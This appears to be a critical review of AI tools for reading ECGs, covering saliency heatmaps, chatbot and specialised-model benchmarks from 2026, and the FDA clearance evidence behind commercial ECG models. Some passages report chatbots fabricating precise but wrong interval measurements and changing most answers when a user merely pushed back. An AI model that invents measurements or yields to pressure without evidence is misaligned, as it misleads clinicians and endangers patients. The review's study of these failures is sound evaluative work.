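Powerful Medical sells Queen of Hearts with heatmaps called ECGxplain. According to the company's October 2025 announcement, they show which regions of the ECG contributed most to the result, "helping clinicians trust and understand AI-assisted results". The announcement cites no experiment in which doctors used the heatmaps and no test of whether they accurately show which parts of the ECG affected the model's output. Greater trust would also be a mixed benefit if it extended to wrong alerts as well as correct ones.

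Hellerman and colleagues describe Queen of Hearts as explainable and think it could help teach doctors the signs of an occlusion. This is plausible because the model detects patterns that doctors can learn to recognise, but their study measured only the model's accuracy.

It did test the confidence level, another aid printed with the result. The table shows how often "OMI" results were correct at each level among suspected patients who did not meet the STEMI criteria. The counts are differences between published totals.

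| Confidence in the "OMI" result | Patients with an occlusion | Patients without one | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 49 | 19 | 72% |
| Medium | 12 | 12 | 50% |
| Low | 6 | 17 | 26% |

The numbers are small, and all three percentages would be lower in a group where occlusions are rarer. A doctor can still use them directly. A low-confidence alert justifies a second look and a repeat ECG, while a high-confidence alert in the same kind of patient justifies an urgent call to the cardiologist. There are no comparable figures for the heatmap, such as how often alerts are correct when it highlights a hyperacute T wave.

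An experiment could show whether the heatmaps help. Doctors would read ECGs with correct and incorrect "OMI" results and see either no heatmap, the real one or one made from a network with random weights. If doctors accepted alerts as readily with the random heatmap as with the real one, the specific areas highlighted by the real heatmap would not be influencing their decisions. The real heatmap would be useful if it helped doctors reject more of the wrong alerts without rejecting more of the correct ones.

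### Explanation or validation

The best argument for explanations is that they can reveal weaknesses that accuracy figures don't show. Van de Leur and colleagues found that ST elevation was among the features that raised the predicted risk of a low ejection fraction, so their model was partly detecting hearts weakened by an acute heart attack. Such patients are common in a large hospital but rare in the general population, and the researchers suggest that this may help explain why the 2019 model did so much worse in Russia. When validation shows that accuracy has fallen, an explanation can suggest why and help a hospital anticipate where it might fall next.

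Wagner and colleagues distinguish between helping a doctor with a single case and auditing a model before hospitals use it. Auditing does not require a clinician to interpret one patient's map. They designed their methods for auditing and for discovering new ECG signs, and state that only studies with cardiologists could show whether individual maps help at the bedside.

Even auditors can miss a shortcut that has no specific location in the tracing. If one hospital's machines filter the signal differently, the effect spreads across the whole recording, and a saliency map may still highlight the familiar waves. Testing the model at another hospital is a better way to find this problem. *Explaining deep learning for ECG using time-localized clusters* (2025) presents a newer display that divides the tracing into segments using features the network has learned, and shows the network's certainty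 about each segment. A clinician could easily mistake this for certainty about the diagnosis.

Patlatzoglou and colleagues suggest that rigorous validation may deserve priority over explanation where accuracy is most important. Similarly, most of the clinicians Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues interviewed did not need to know how a program reached its answer if it was accurate enough. One said that in clinical practice "I actually want to know less", because doctors already have too much information to handle. However, accuracy has to be established for the clinician's own patients, and developers often have figures only from elsewhere.

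For a hidden condition such as low ejection fraction, local validation should count for more at the bedside than a saliency map, because it shows how often alerts are correct in similar patients, which even a faithful map cannot show. When Storås and colleagues interviewed two physicians about the heatmaps, the physicians asked to see the predicted probabilities and the mix of patients in the data.

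## General chatbots and specialised language models reading ECG images

A clinician who uploads a photograph of an ECG to a chatbot may receive a written report that names the rhythm, gives several intervals and lists the leads with abnormal ST segments. Unlike a saliency map, the report contains statements that a reader can check against the tracing. In tests published in 2026, however, many of these statements were wrong, and chatbots often missed abnormalities that trained readers can see.

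### From picture to text

A multimodal language model first cuts the picture into small squares (patches), and a vision encoder turns these into lists of numbers (tokens). *Teach Multimodal LLMs to Comprehend Electrocardiographic Images* (2024) describes this design in PULSE, a language model specialised for ECG pictures. A projector converts the image tokens into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then generates its answer piece by piece, choosing each piece based on its probability given the picture and the text so far.

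Clinically important differences on an ECG can be smaller than a single patch. If a ten-second tracing 250 mm wide fills a picture 1,000 pixels wide, one millimetre is four pixels, less than a third of the width of a 14-pixel patch. A rise of 1 mm in two neighbouring leads can meet the STEMI criteria, so the tokens would have to preserve a four-pixel shift in the height of a thin line. A normal PR interval of 160 milliseconds and a prolonged one of 210 would differ by five pixels. These differences become even smaller if the system shrinks the picture first.

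A rule-based program measures an interval by subtracting one time from another. A language model does not do this unless it also runs a separate measuring program. It can write "PR interval 160 ms" simply because that phrase is likely in a report on a normal ECG.

Stelling, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics*, suggest that vision encoders lose the fine detail needed to judge ST segments but keep coarser features such as QRS width. Consistent with this, five chatbots correctly classified the QRS complex as narrow or wide in 66–91% of readings, but the ST segment and T wave in only 20–42%. The second task was also harder to get right by guessing, because it had five possible answers instead of two.

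Some neural networks trained on labelled ECG images detect low ejection fraction well, so the image format cannot fully explain the errors of general models. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ECG-R1*, attribute these errors mainly to a shortage of good ECG examples in the models' training data.

### Models that also receive the voltages

Jin and colleagues' specialised model, ECG-R1, has one encoder for the picture and another for the voltages. During training, the researchers randomly withheld either the picture or the voltages so that the model would work with either a paper ECG or a digital file. An older model, GEM, passes the voltages through a component designed for pictures. GEM's score for correct diagnoses fell by up to 28% when the researchers removed the picture.

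Jin and colleagues also wanted ECG-R1 to explain its answers. They used a conventional program to measure the waves on each ECG, and another language model to turn the measurements into 30,000 worked examples that followed the reading steps in a textbook. ECG-R1 thus learned partly from the kind of measurements that rule-based software makes. But when it reads a new ECG, it generates its numbers as text.

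A model that receives the voltages can still be inaccurate. Oh, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark*, tested OpenTSLM, which receives only the voltages, on yes-or-no questions about 17 ECG diagnoses. It was right 52–54% of the time, barely better than guessing. OpenTSLM was the smallest model in the comparison, which may explain its poor result.

### Test results from 2026

The ECGs in these tests come from different sources. *Performance of Vision-Enabled Large Language Models in Image-Based Electrocardiogram Interpretation* (Soubh, Rasenack and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from consecutive patients on a heart rhythm ward in Göttingen, Germany. *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* compared chatbots, doctors and Queen of Hearts on ECGs from patients whose arteries had been examined by angiography. *CardioBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026)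 included ECG reading among 13 tasks based on records from a Shanghai hospital.

| Study | General models | ECGs | Reference standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soubh and colleagues | ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and three others | 70 | Consensus of two physicians | Balanced accuracy 50–62% |
| Stelling and colleagues | ChatGPT-5.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.1, ERNIE 5.0 | 13, each read five times | Earlier clinical readings, reviewed by the researchers | Accuracy 52–65% |
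| Jin and colleagues | GPT-5.1 Instant, Gemini 3 Pro | 2,381 | Reference answers, with a language model as grader | Diagnosis scores of 31 and 13 out of 100 |
| Oh and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and others | More than 6,400 | Database labels that agreed with automatic measurements | GPT-5.2 right on 64–68% of yes-or-no diagnoses |
| *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* | ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro | 36 | Angiography | 13 and 14 of 24 occlusions found |
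| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and five others | Part of a set of 2,263 items | Answers by 16 cardiology physicians, checked by two senior cardiologists | Average score of 17 out of 100 |

None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, which may do better. The scores in the table are not directly comparable because the questions and scoring differ. Balanced accuracy, for example, is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a program that answers "no" to every question scores 50%.

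A chatbot's ordinary accuracy can be fairly high even when it finds very little. In Göttingen, ChatGPT-5 answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, but always giving the most common answer would have scored 79%. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, always giving the most common answer would have scored 75.6%, well above every chatbot. In *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model*, the older GPT-4o was right on 66% of 928 ECG images, whereas calling every image free of a heart attack would have been right on 74%.

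The chatbots compared best with doctors at detecting occlusions. ChatGPT 5.2 found 13 of the 24 occlusions and raised one false alarm among 12 other patients. Five emergency medicine specialists, deciding by majority vote, found 16, also with one false alarm. Queen of Hearts found 23 but raised four false alarms. With so few patients, the small gap between ChatGPT and the specialists could be due to chance, but the much larger gap between ChatGPT and Queen of Hearts is less likely to be.

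Specialised language models score far higher than general chatbots on some benchmarks. Jin and colleagues report diagnosis scores of 80 for ECG-R1 and 66 for PULSE, compared with 31 for GPT-5.1. On the Göttingen ward ECGs, however, PULSE had a balanced accuracy of 64%, only slightly above ChatGPT-5's 62%. A shorter prompt raised PULSE's balanced accuracy to 69%. The specialised models may do better on benchmarks partly because they were trained on data from the same sources. Oh and colleagues note that ECG-R1's training data included the two databases from which they drew their own test.

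### What a pilot with 20 textbook ECGs can establish

*Pilot Study Comparing Emergency Physician and Artificial Intelligence-supported Interpretations of Electrocardiograms* (Gün, 2026) reports a much more favourable result. ChatGPT-4 and one experienced emergency physician read 20 ECGs from two teaching websites. They agreed fully on 18, including all six heart attacks and all six cases of common arrhythmias such as atrial fibrillation.

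A chatbot and a physician could agree because they made the same mistake. Gün reduced this risk by also checking the chatbot's answers against the websites' explanations. But those explanations are public, and the chatbot may have been trained on both them and the pictures, so the study can't show whether it read the ECGs or recognised well-known examples.

Every ECG in Gün's study showed an abnormality, so the study could not measure how often ChatGPT-4 raises false alarms on normal ECGs. Several conditions, such as high potassium, appeared only once. The confidence interval for agreement on high potassium runs from 21% to 100%, and even the overall figure of 90% has an interval of 69% to 98%.

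ChatGPT-4 performed very differently on the Göttingen ward ECGs, where it detected none of nine cases of atrial fibrillation and one of 14 significant ST-segment changes. Textbooks use clear examples, whereas ward patients often have several abnormalities at once or measurements close to a threshold. The Göttingen ECGs were also recorded at 50 mm per second, twice the usual paper speed in many countries. The prompt stated this speed, but the difference may still have made the tracings less familiar to the chatbots.

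Gün describes one of the two disagreements inconsistently. The ECG showed torsades de pointes, a fast and dangerous ventricular rhythm in which the QRS complexes seem to twist around the baseline. According to the abstract, ChatGPT-4 recognised the rhythm but failed to recommend intravenous magnesium, the standard first treatment. According to the results section, however, it mistook the rhythm for a different ventricular tachycardia. A second reader scoring the answers independently might have caught the contradiction.

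### Invented measurements

*Diagnosing as Cardiologists Do* (2026) includes two ECG reports, from GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL, that give precise but wrong measurements. Both models missed atrial fibrillation and a complete right bundle branch block, and both gave a PR interval of about 160 milliseconds. Atrial fibrillation has no distinct P waves, so there was no PR interval to measure. The models also gave QRS durations of 90 and 80 milliseconds, although a complete bundle branch block widens the QRS complex to at least 120 milliseconds. These reports are not evidence of how often such errors occur, since researchers presenting a rival system may have chosen them to show its advantages.

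Stelling and colleagues found that chatbots' average error in estimating heart rate ranged from 15 beats per minute for ChatGPT-5.3 to 47 for Grok 4.1. An error of 47 could make a normal rate look dangerously fast. A clinician can check the rate in a few seconds by counting QRS complexes, and the ECG machine usually prints it.

### A correct diagnosis with wrong reasons

Oh and colleagues designed their test to find cases where a model gives the right diagnosis but cannot support it. They first ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether an ECG shows left bundle branch block. The model then has to choose a relevant criterion and say whether the ECG meets it. Next, it has to identify the leads and the part of the tracing that show the finding, select the right range for any measurement, and decide whether the evidence is sufficient. It repeats these steps for every finding the diagnosis requires.

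No model completed the whole sequence without a mistake in more than about 7% of cases. Two physicians, a general practitioner and an internist, did so in 51–76% of cases on a subset of 147 ECGs. On that subset, ECG-R1's first answers were correct almost as often as the physicians' (74–85%, compared with 81–86%), but it completed only 7–8% of the sequences.

The completion figures somewhat exaggerate the models' weakness. Cases average about eight steps, and a reader who is right 90% of the time at each step would complete only 43% of eight-step cases. Specialised models also had trouble with the unfamiliar answer options. Even on individual steps, though, ECG-R1 was far less accurate than the physicians. It picked the correct part of the tracing 26–38% of the time and the correct measurement range 24–30% of the time, while the physicians were right at least 93% of the time on both.

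General models seem to have much less trouble with medical knowledge than with reading ECG images. When Oh and colleagues supplied the correct findings in words, Gemini 3 Flash's diagnostic accuracy rose from 58–64% to 91–92%. A clinician may therefore get better advice by describing the findings than by uploading the image, but only if the clinician has read the ECG correctly.

### Missed emergencies

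In Göttingen, the general chatbots missed most of the 14 ST-segment changes that suggested a poor blood supply to the heart. Gemini 2.5 found the most, with three, but raised 13 false alarms. ChatGPT-5 found two, ChatGPT-4 found one, and Copilot and Claude Sonnet 4 answered "no" for all 70 ECGs. A clinician who combined all the chatbots' answers would still have missed at least eight of the 14.

Slow responses are also a problem in an emergency. ChatGPT-5 had the highest overall accuracy in the study but took a median of 4.6 minutes to begin answering, and once took 14 minutes. Copilot took three seconds. Waiting several minutes for a reading that misses most ST-segment changes would waste time when a patient may have a blocked artery.

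### Different answers to the same image

Stelling and colleagues submitted each ECG five times, each time in a new conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the most consistent answers (an average kappa of 0.73) but had the lowest accuracy, 52.3%. ERNIE 5.0 had the highest accuracy, 64.9%, and a kappa of only 0.03. Although kappa can be misleadingly low when most ECGs share the same correct answer, these results still show that a clinician cannot confirm a reading by asking again, because a chatbot can repeat the same mistake.

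Challenging a chatbot's answer is also an unreliable way to check it. In *Conviction Without Evidence*, Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) gave a leading multimodal model 60 Italian medical exam questions with images, including ECGs, X-rays and skin photographs. They then asked whether it was sure and told it to reconsider. After this first challenge, which contained no new information, the model changed 62.5% of its answers. When the researchers claimed that three specialists preferred another answer, it changed 94.4%.

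If a clinician tells the chatbot that they suspect atrial fibrillation, it may therefore agree largely regardless of what the tracing shows. The exam questions covered many kinds of image, so the percentages may differ for ECGs alone.

### Answers drawn from the clinical story

In Felizzi and colleagues' ten runs with the image and ten without it, the model answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly every time. It answered only four questions correctly with the image but not without it. The researchers then replaced each image with a blank one. The model's responses mentioned the missing image for 35 questions but still gave a confident answer to 29 of them.

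A chatbot can reasonably use the patient's symptoms and history when it reads an ECG, as doctors do, but a clinician may then mistake its answer for independent evidence from the ECG. If the prompt describes a 60-year-old smoker with crushing chest pain, an answer of "probable heart attack" may only repeat what the clinician already suspected.

A test with real patient data had a similar result. In *ECG Mirage*, Liang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) asked four models to predict admission to intensive care and clinical deterioration. The models did not perform consistently better when given the patient's own ECG. The ECGs did contain useful information. After additional training, accuracy in predicting intensive care admission was about 16.5 percentage points higher with the patient's own ECG than with a mismatched one.

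Soubh and colleagues removed the machine's printed interpretation from the ECG images before testing the chatbots, but a clinician photographing an ordinary printout may leave it in. If the rule-based program has wrongly printed "atrial fibrillation", a chatbot could copy the error and add a convincing explanation. The clinician would then seem to have two opinions, although the second was copied from the first. It is safer to crop out the printed diagnosis and ask about the tracing before adding the patient's history.

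### Checking the text line by line

If a chatbot reports "ST elevation in leads II, III and aVF, consistent with an inferior heart attack", a clinician can check those three leads, whereas a score of 0.80 for an occlusion doesn't include a finding to check. If the ST segments are level, the chatbot's stated reason is wrong. If they are raised, the clinician has found a recognised warning sign and can act on it, regardless of how the chatbot produced the sentence.

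But a line-by-line check of the report finds false statements more easily than omissions. If the report omits a raised ST segment in V2, the reader will find it only by examining V2 anyway. Even verifying "sinus rhythm, no acute changes" requires reading the whole ECG. Many of the Göttingen errors were omissions, so a clinician who checked only the abnormalities the chatbots mentioned would have missed most of the ST-segment changes.

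The text may also fail to describe how the model reached its answer. Oh and colleagues point out that developers often train ECG models on explanations written by other language models that never saw the tracing, so the model can learn to produce the textbook description for a diagnosis. When the researchers withheld the ECG, the accuracy of ECG-R1's first diagnosis fell to chance, so it had been using the tracing. Yet the three models tested still got, on average, 72–91% as far through the reasoning steps as they had with the correct ECG. Some of this is expected, because a model can choose a criterion from medical knowledge alone.

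This matters less for a visible finding, which the clinician can judge directly, than for a hidden condition such as a low ejection fraction. As with a saliency map, the clinician can confirm the inverted T waves that the text cites but can't confirm from the ECG that the ventricle is weak.

A dedicated model that outputs only a score is easier to validate than a chatbot, whose wording and conclusions can change between runs. Companies can also change a chatbot's underlying model without changing its name. Soubh and colleagues could not see the exact versions they were using and had to exclude Grok 4 after the platform disclosed that it had sometimes sent queries to ChatGPT-4 without telling users.

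None of these studies measured what clinicians decide after reading a chatbot's ECG report. Four cardiologists rated reports for Jin and colleagues, giving GPT-5.1 an average of 2.83 out of 5 for accuracy and ECG-R1 an average of 4.34. The cardiologists were looking for mistakes, which a busy doctor may not do. Even physicians trained to use AI became less accurate when researchers planted errors in a chatbot's written advice. An experiment could show doctors the same wrong diagnosis as a score, as a short label or with a fluent explanation, and compare how often they accept each version.

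### Using a general chatbot for a patient's ECG

In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on the use its maker intends. A company that marketed a chatbot for diagnosing heart disease from ECGs would normally need clearance for that purpose. But a chatbot offered for general use may interpret an ECG image even though no regulator has reviewed how well it does so.

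A clinician who consults such a chatbot remains responsible for the medical decision and is still bound by the hospital's rules and privacy law. An ECG printout often carries the patient's name and date of birth, which the clinician should remove before uploading the image to a service the hospital has not approved. Jin and colleagues describe ECG-R1, a specialised model, as a research tool and say that clinical use would require prospective testing at several sites, monitoring and regulatory review.

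## US clearance and the evidence behind it

Unlike the maker of a general chatbot, a company that sells a dedicated ECG model in the United States must first satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The FDA mainly asks how accurate the model is. Companies have usually answered with studies of past records, in which no clinician saw or acted on the model's output.

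### 510(k) and De Novo

Most ECG software reaches the US market through 510(k) clearance. The company has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise new questions about safety or effectiveness. The company does not have to show that the product helps patients live longer or feel better.

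Rule-based programs took the 510(k) route. Innolitics' *DEN230003 · Viz. Ai, Inc. · QXO · Aug 3, 2023 · Cardiovascular*, a copy of an FDA record, lists a February 2015 510(k) for 12SL, GE's ECG analysis program. A new version of a program can cite an older one as its predicate, and the chain of predicates can go back to devices sold before May 1976, when the current law took effect.

A new type of device has no predicate. If its risk is low or moderate, the company can ask for De Novo authorization, in which FDA defines a new class of device and sets special rules for it. Later products can use the first one as their predicate.

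FDA created the class that covers most of the newer ECG models on 3 August 2023, when it authorized Viz HCM, a program that looks for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease in which the heart muscle becomes abnormally thick. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM* describes the class as software that suggests a single condition as a basis for further testing. The class excludes software that detects abnormal rhythms, but it includes a Tempus model that predicts atrial fibrillation within the next year, because that model does not report the rhythm on the tracing.

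Eight weeks later, the FDA cleared Anumana's low ejection fraction model with Viz HCM as its predicate (FDA, 2023). It then cleared two competitors' models with Anumana's as the predicate, one from Tempus in July 2025 (FDA, 2025) and one from Bunkerhill that September (FDA, 2025). In 2026, the FDA cleared two more Anumana models, one for pulmonary hypertension (high pressure in the arteries of the lungs) and one for cardiac amyloidosis (FDA, 2026). Both used a newer version of Anumana's low ejection fraction model as their predicate.

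"Equivalent" therefore refers to the purpose of the software and the questions it raises, not to the disease or the accuracy. Each company still needed its own accuracy study. The special rules require test data from at least three geographically diverse sites, none of it used in training. Viz.ai's study used three hospitals in Massachusetts, two of them in the Boston area.

Companies often call these decisions approvals, as in *Viz.ai Receives First De Novo Approval by the FDA* (2023). The FDA itself uses "approval" for a stricter process that applies mainly to the highest-risk devices.

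### Why the decision support exemption does not cover ECG models

Not all medical software counts as a device in the United States. In 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support, which is software that helps health professionals make decisions about patients. To qualify, a program must meet four criteria:

- It does not analyse a medical image, or a pattern or signal from equipment that records signals.
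- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions or makes recommendations to them.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

ECG software fails the first criterion set out in Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) because an ECG machine records a signal. This applies even to rule-based software, whose findings clinicians can check. A program might qualify if it recommended treatment using only a cardiologist's written diagnosis of atrial fibrillation and the patient's history, and showed its reasoning.

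Alone, the fourth criterion could separate findings whose basis a clinician can review on the tracing from hidden conditions. But the first criterion already excludes ECG models, so FDA does not have to decide whether a saliency map would be enough for independent review.

FDA revised its guidance on the exemption on 6 January 2026, replacing a 2022 version. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists the document as final. Chen's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) reports another revision on 29 January, though FDA's page gives only the month. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the January revision keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental move towards deregulation.

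National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that FDA will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment. In the Brno experiment, a single wrong suggestion misled doctors more than a list did, so the change favours a format with a known risk of automation bias. ECG models remain regulated, however, because they still fail the first criterion.

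*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) criticises FDA for issuing the revision without asking for public comment. The paper calls this unusual for changes of this size and notes that the guidance never specifically mentions artificial intelligence, although FDA's commissioner presented the guidance as a way to promote AI innovation.

### The products and their studies

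The table shows the main evidence for eight products. All figures except those for Queen of Hearts come from FDA's summaries. Innolitics' *K233549 · Tempus AI, Inc. · SBQ · Jun 21, 2024 · Cardiovascular* reproduces the summary for Tempus's atrial fibrillation model.

| Product and condition | Route and date | Patients or records tested | Sensitivity | Specificity | Intended patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
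| Viz HCM: hypertrophic cardiomyopathy | De Novo, August 2023 | 3,196 | 68.4% | 99.1% | Adults without a pacemaker |
| Anumana: ejection fraction of 40% or less | 510(k), September 2023 | 13,960 | 84.5% | 83.6% | Adults at risk of heart failure |
| Tempus: atrial fibrillation within a year | 510(k), June 2024 | 4,017 | 31% | 92% | Aged 65 or over, no known atrial fibrillation |
| Tempus: ejection fraction of 40% or less | 510(k), July 2025 | 14,924 | 86% | 83% | Aged 40 or over, at risk of heart failure |
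| Bunkerhill: ejection fraction of 40% or less | 510(k), September 2025 | 15,994 | 82.7% | 83.2% | Adults at risk, low ejection fraction not already diagnosed |
| Anumana: pulmonary hypertension | 510(k), 2026 | 21,066 | 73.0% | 74.4% | Adults with breathlessness |
| Anumana: cardiac amyloidosis | 510(k), April 2026 | 25,525 | 78.9% | 91.2% | Adults with signs or symptoms that suggest the disease |
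| Queen of Hearts: urgent acute coronary syndrome | De Novo, announced September 2026 | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | Patients with a suspected heart attack |

The table is incomplete. The FDA also cleared a tool from Eko for detecting low ejection fraction, which combines the ECG with heart sounds (FDA, 2024). Tempus reportedly obtained clearance for a pulmonary hypertension model in August 2026, but the model's accuracy figures are not available for comparison.

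A negative result from a cleared model may lower a patient's estimated risk only slightly. In the study of Tempus's atrial fibrillation model, about 6% of patients were diagnosed with the condition within a year. The risk was 19% after a positive result and about 5% after a negative one. Of the patients who developed the condition, 69% had received a negative result, reported as "no increased risk".

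FDA's summary for the pulmonary hypertension model shows how much the PPV depends on the patients tested. Almost half of the patients in the study had the disease, and the published counts give a PPV of 72%. Anumana estimated that only 4.36% of breathless adults who have an ECG have the disease, which lowers the PPV to 11.5%. The summary also gives a PPV of 28.7%, labeled "Validation Study", which does not match the study's counts. It would match a group in which about 12% of patients had the disease, so the company may have assumed that figure without stating it. A clinician who read only the 28.7% would expect more than twice as many alerts to be correct as Anumana's estimate implies.

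### Anumana's four-site study

Anumana's low ejection fraction model has the most publicly documented history, from Mayo Clinic's research to commercial clearance. The company trained the cleared version on records from Mayo Clinic, where 93,722 patients had an ECG and an echocardiogram within two weeks of each other. It then tested the model on 4,000 patients from each of four other US health systems.

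The study included adults with a digital ECG and an echocardiogram no more than 30 days later. The researchers worked backwards from the date each site joined, which made it harder to pick favourable cases. They paired each patient's latest echocardiogram with the latest unpaced ECG before it. After the model rejected the recordings it could not use, 13,960 patients remained.

More than two years after clearance, Carter, Johnson and Strom (2026) published *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, which evidently reports the same study. The counts below are reconstructed from the percentages and may be off by a few patients.

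| | Ejection fraction of 40% or less | Ejection fraction above 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 926 | 2,110 |
| Negative result | 170 | 10,754 |

About 30.5% of positive results were correct, and 1.6% of patients with a negative result had a low ejection fraction. The model met Anumana's preset target of at least 80% for both sensitivity and specificity.

This is good evidence that the model works outside Mayo Clinic, because the sites were independent, the sample was large and every patient had an echocardiogram to check the model's result against. But this also meant that the study could not include patients without an echocardiogram.

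### How the paired echocardiogram selects patients

In the study by Carter and colleagues, clinicians had chosen every patient for an echocardiogram, the same kind of selection that affects training data. The researchers call this population "generally unselected", which is true only in the sense that they did not choose patients by diagnosis.

EAGLE shows how strong this selection can be. In its usual-care group, only 18% of patients had an echocardiogram within 90 days. The model had flagged 12.5% of those patients, compared with 6% of the whole group, so a study limited to scanned patients would have about doubled the share with a positive model result.

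As in the earlier audit example, leaving out unscanned patients tends to raise the measured sensitivity and lower the measured specificity. In EAGLE's usual-care group, flagged patients were 2.2 times as likely to have a scan as the others. If the same was true at Anumana's four sites, and disease made no further difference to who had a scan, the model's sensitivity among everyone with an ECG would be about 71% instead of 84.5%, and its specificity about 92% instead of 83.6%. These numbers are only a rough illustration, since EAGLE used an earlier version of the model and mostly primary care patients.

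The results in FDA's summary weakly suggest the same pattern. Among patients with a history of heart failure or a heart attack, the model had higher sensitivity and lower specificity than in the study as a whole. Sensitivity must therefore have been lower among patients without such a history, the people a screening programme most needs to reach.

The study also included patients with known heart failure, so some of the 926 correct alerts must have concerned weak hearts that doctors already knew about. Those alerts count as successes in an accuracy study, but clinicians in EAGLE found similar ones pointless. Bunkerhill's label avoids this problem by limiting the model to people without an existing diagnosis.

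### A negative result as a reason to skip the scan

Carter and colleagues note that 78% of the results were negative. They suggest that a negative result might let doctors defer an echocardiogram when the patient has no other clinical findings.

Applied to everyone in the study, that policy would have avoided about 10,900 scans and missed 170 of the 1,096 patients with a low ejection fraction. That is roughly one missed patient for every 64 scans avoided, or 1.6%. Carter and colleagues propose a narrower policy for patients with no other findings, whose risk is probably below that average. But doctors already have less reason to scan these patients, so the policy would avoid fewer scans than the 78% suggests.

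The proposal also goes further than the label. FDA wrote that a negative result "should not rule out further non-invasive evaluation" in a patient at high risk. Both positions can be right if clinicians correctly sort patients into high and low risk before they look at the result. No one has tested whether they do, or whether a negative result makes them less worried about a breathless patient. A trial could randomly assign low-risk patients with negative results to an immediate or a deferred scan and compare how many weak hearts doctors found late.

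### Clinician behaviour and patient outcomes

In its decision on Viz HCM, FDA lists "overreliance on device output for follow-up" among the risks of this whole class of software. Companies must address this risk through labelling and human factors testing, which examines whether users understand the product and can operate it safely.

For Viz HCM, that testing involved 16 clinicians and two scenarios. None made an error using the software, and 15 of the 16 acknowledged the alert. All showed that they understood the output and would not rely on it to make a diagnosis. This is useful evidence about comprehension but weak evidence about behaviour, because people in a test know which answer sounds responsible, and a busy clinician with a real patient may act differently. The summary does not describe a comparison of decisions with correct and incorrect alerts, which is how the experiments on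 automation bias measured reliance.

FDA's list of risks does not include underreliance. The agency may have left it out because a clinician who ignores a correct alert leaves the patient no worse off than without the software. But the patient then misses the benefit that justifies the device.

FDA also had to judge whether a test on cardiologists was enough for software that other doctors would use. It reasoned that non-specialists would probably be more inclined than cardiologists to refer patients for follow-up, which is what the software is for, but it cites no evidence for this. In EAGLE, published two years earlier, primary care teams ordered no echocardiogram for half of the patients flagged for low ejection fraction. The diseases differ, but the result gives reason to doubt FDA's assumption.

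None of the seven summaries reports whether patients lived longer or stayed out of hospital. Healio's *AI-powered device to identify low LV ejection fraction gains FDA 510(k) clearance* (2023) reports that Anumana mentioned the EAGLE trial alongside the four-site study when it announced its first clearance. FDA's summary relies on the four-site study for its clinical evidence. EAGLE is relevant, but it tested a model trained to find an ejection fraction of 35% or less, while Anumana trained the cleared version to find one of 40% or less.

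### Small groups and missing diagnoses

Anumana's label lists women who have recently given birth among the patients at risk of heart failure, but the FDA's summary gives no separate result for them. Patients in the validation study averaged 66 years old, and sensitivity was lower in younger patients, so the overall 84.5% may be too high for this group.

The summary reports no statistically significant difference in accuracy between racial and ethnic groups, but some groups were too small to show one. About 2.2% of the sample was Asian. If low ejection fraction was as common among these patients as in the whole study, only about 24 of them had it. A sensitivity of 84.5% would then be uncertain by roughly 15 percentage points in either direction. For Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, the same calculation gives four or five cases, too few for a useful estimate.

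Accuracy can also differ between larger groups of patients. Viz HCM found 75% of the men with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy but only 61% of the women. Anumana's amyloidosis model had a sensitivity of 87.6% for one main form of the disease and 69.4% for an inherited form. Its specificity was 92.9% on ECGs from Philips machines and 80.3% on those from GE machines, so patients without amyloidosis were almost three times as likely to receive a false alert if they were recorded on a GE machine. FDA notes that differences between the study sites may partly explain this, but a hospital with GE machines would still want to check its own rate of false alerts.

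Clinicians can't assume that models for the same condition share the same weaknesses. Anumana's low ejection fraction model was less sensitive in younger patients, and it was worse at telling who had the condition among patients who had had a heart attack. Bunkerhill's model showed the opposite pattern in both groups.

A different weakness of the Viz HCM study is that its negative group may have included patients with undiagnosed HCM, which FDA describes as hard to diagnose. Researchers counted patients as free of the disease if their charts did not mention it, and checked heart images only when these were available. If any of these patients did have HCM, the researchers counted correct alerts as false positives and missed cases as correct negatives.

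### Updates after clearance

The FDA cleared the pulmonary hypertension and amyloidosis models together with a plan for future changes. Anumana may update them without a new 510(k) if it follows the plan, tests the new version on past records and shows that accuracy has improved. Users must receive notice of each update.

This lets patients benefit from a better model sooner. But developers can reuse most of the old test data, because only 10% of the test data must be new for the pulmonary hypertension model and 20% for the amyloidosis model. If developers repeatedly choose the version that does best on largely the same patients, some of the improvement may not carry over to other patients. An update can also change which patients a model flags, so a hospital's earlier audit may no longer apply.

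### What the labels ask of clinicians

The labels limit how clinicians should use a result. Some of the instructions are easy to follow, but others require a judgement that clinicians cannot make from the tracing.

| Instruction | Product | What the clinician can check |
|---|---|---|
| Do not use on a paced rhythm | All three low ejection fraction models in the table above | The patient's record and, usually, the tracing |
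| Do not use under the age of 40 | Tempus | The patient's age |
| Do not repeat within 12 months | Tempus | Earlier results, if the record shows them |
| Do not start treatment because of the result | Tempus | Whether an echocardiogram has confirmed it |
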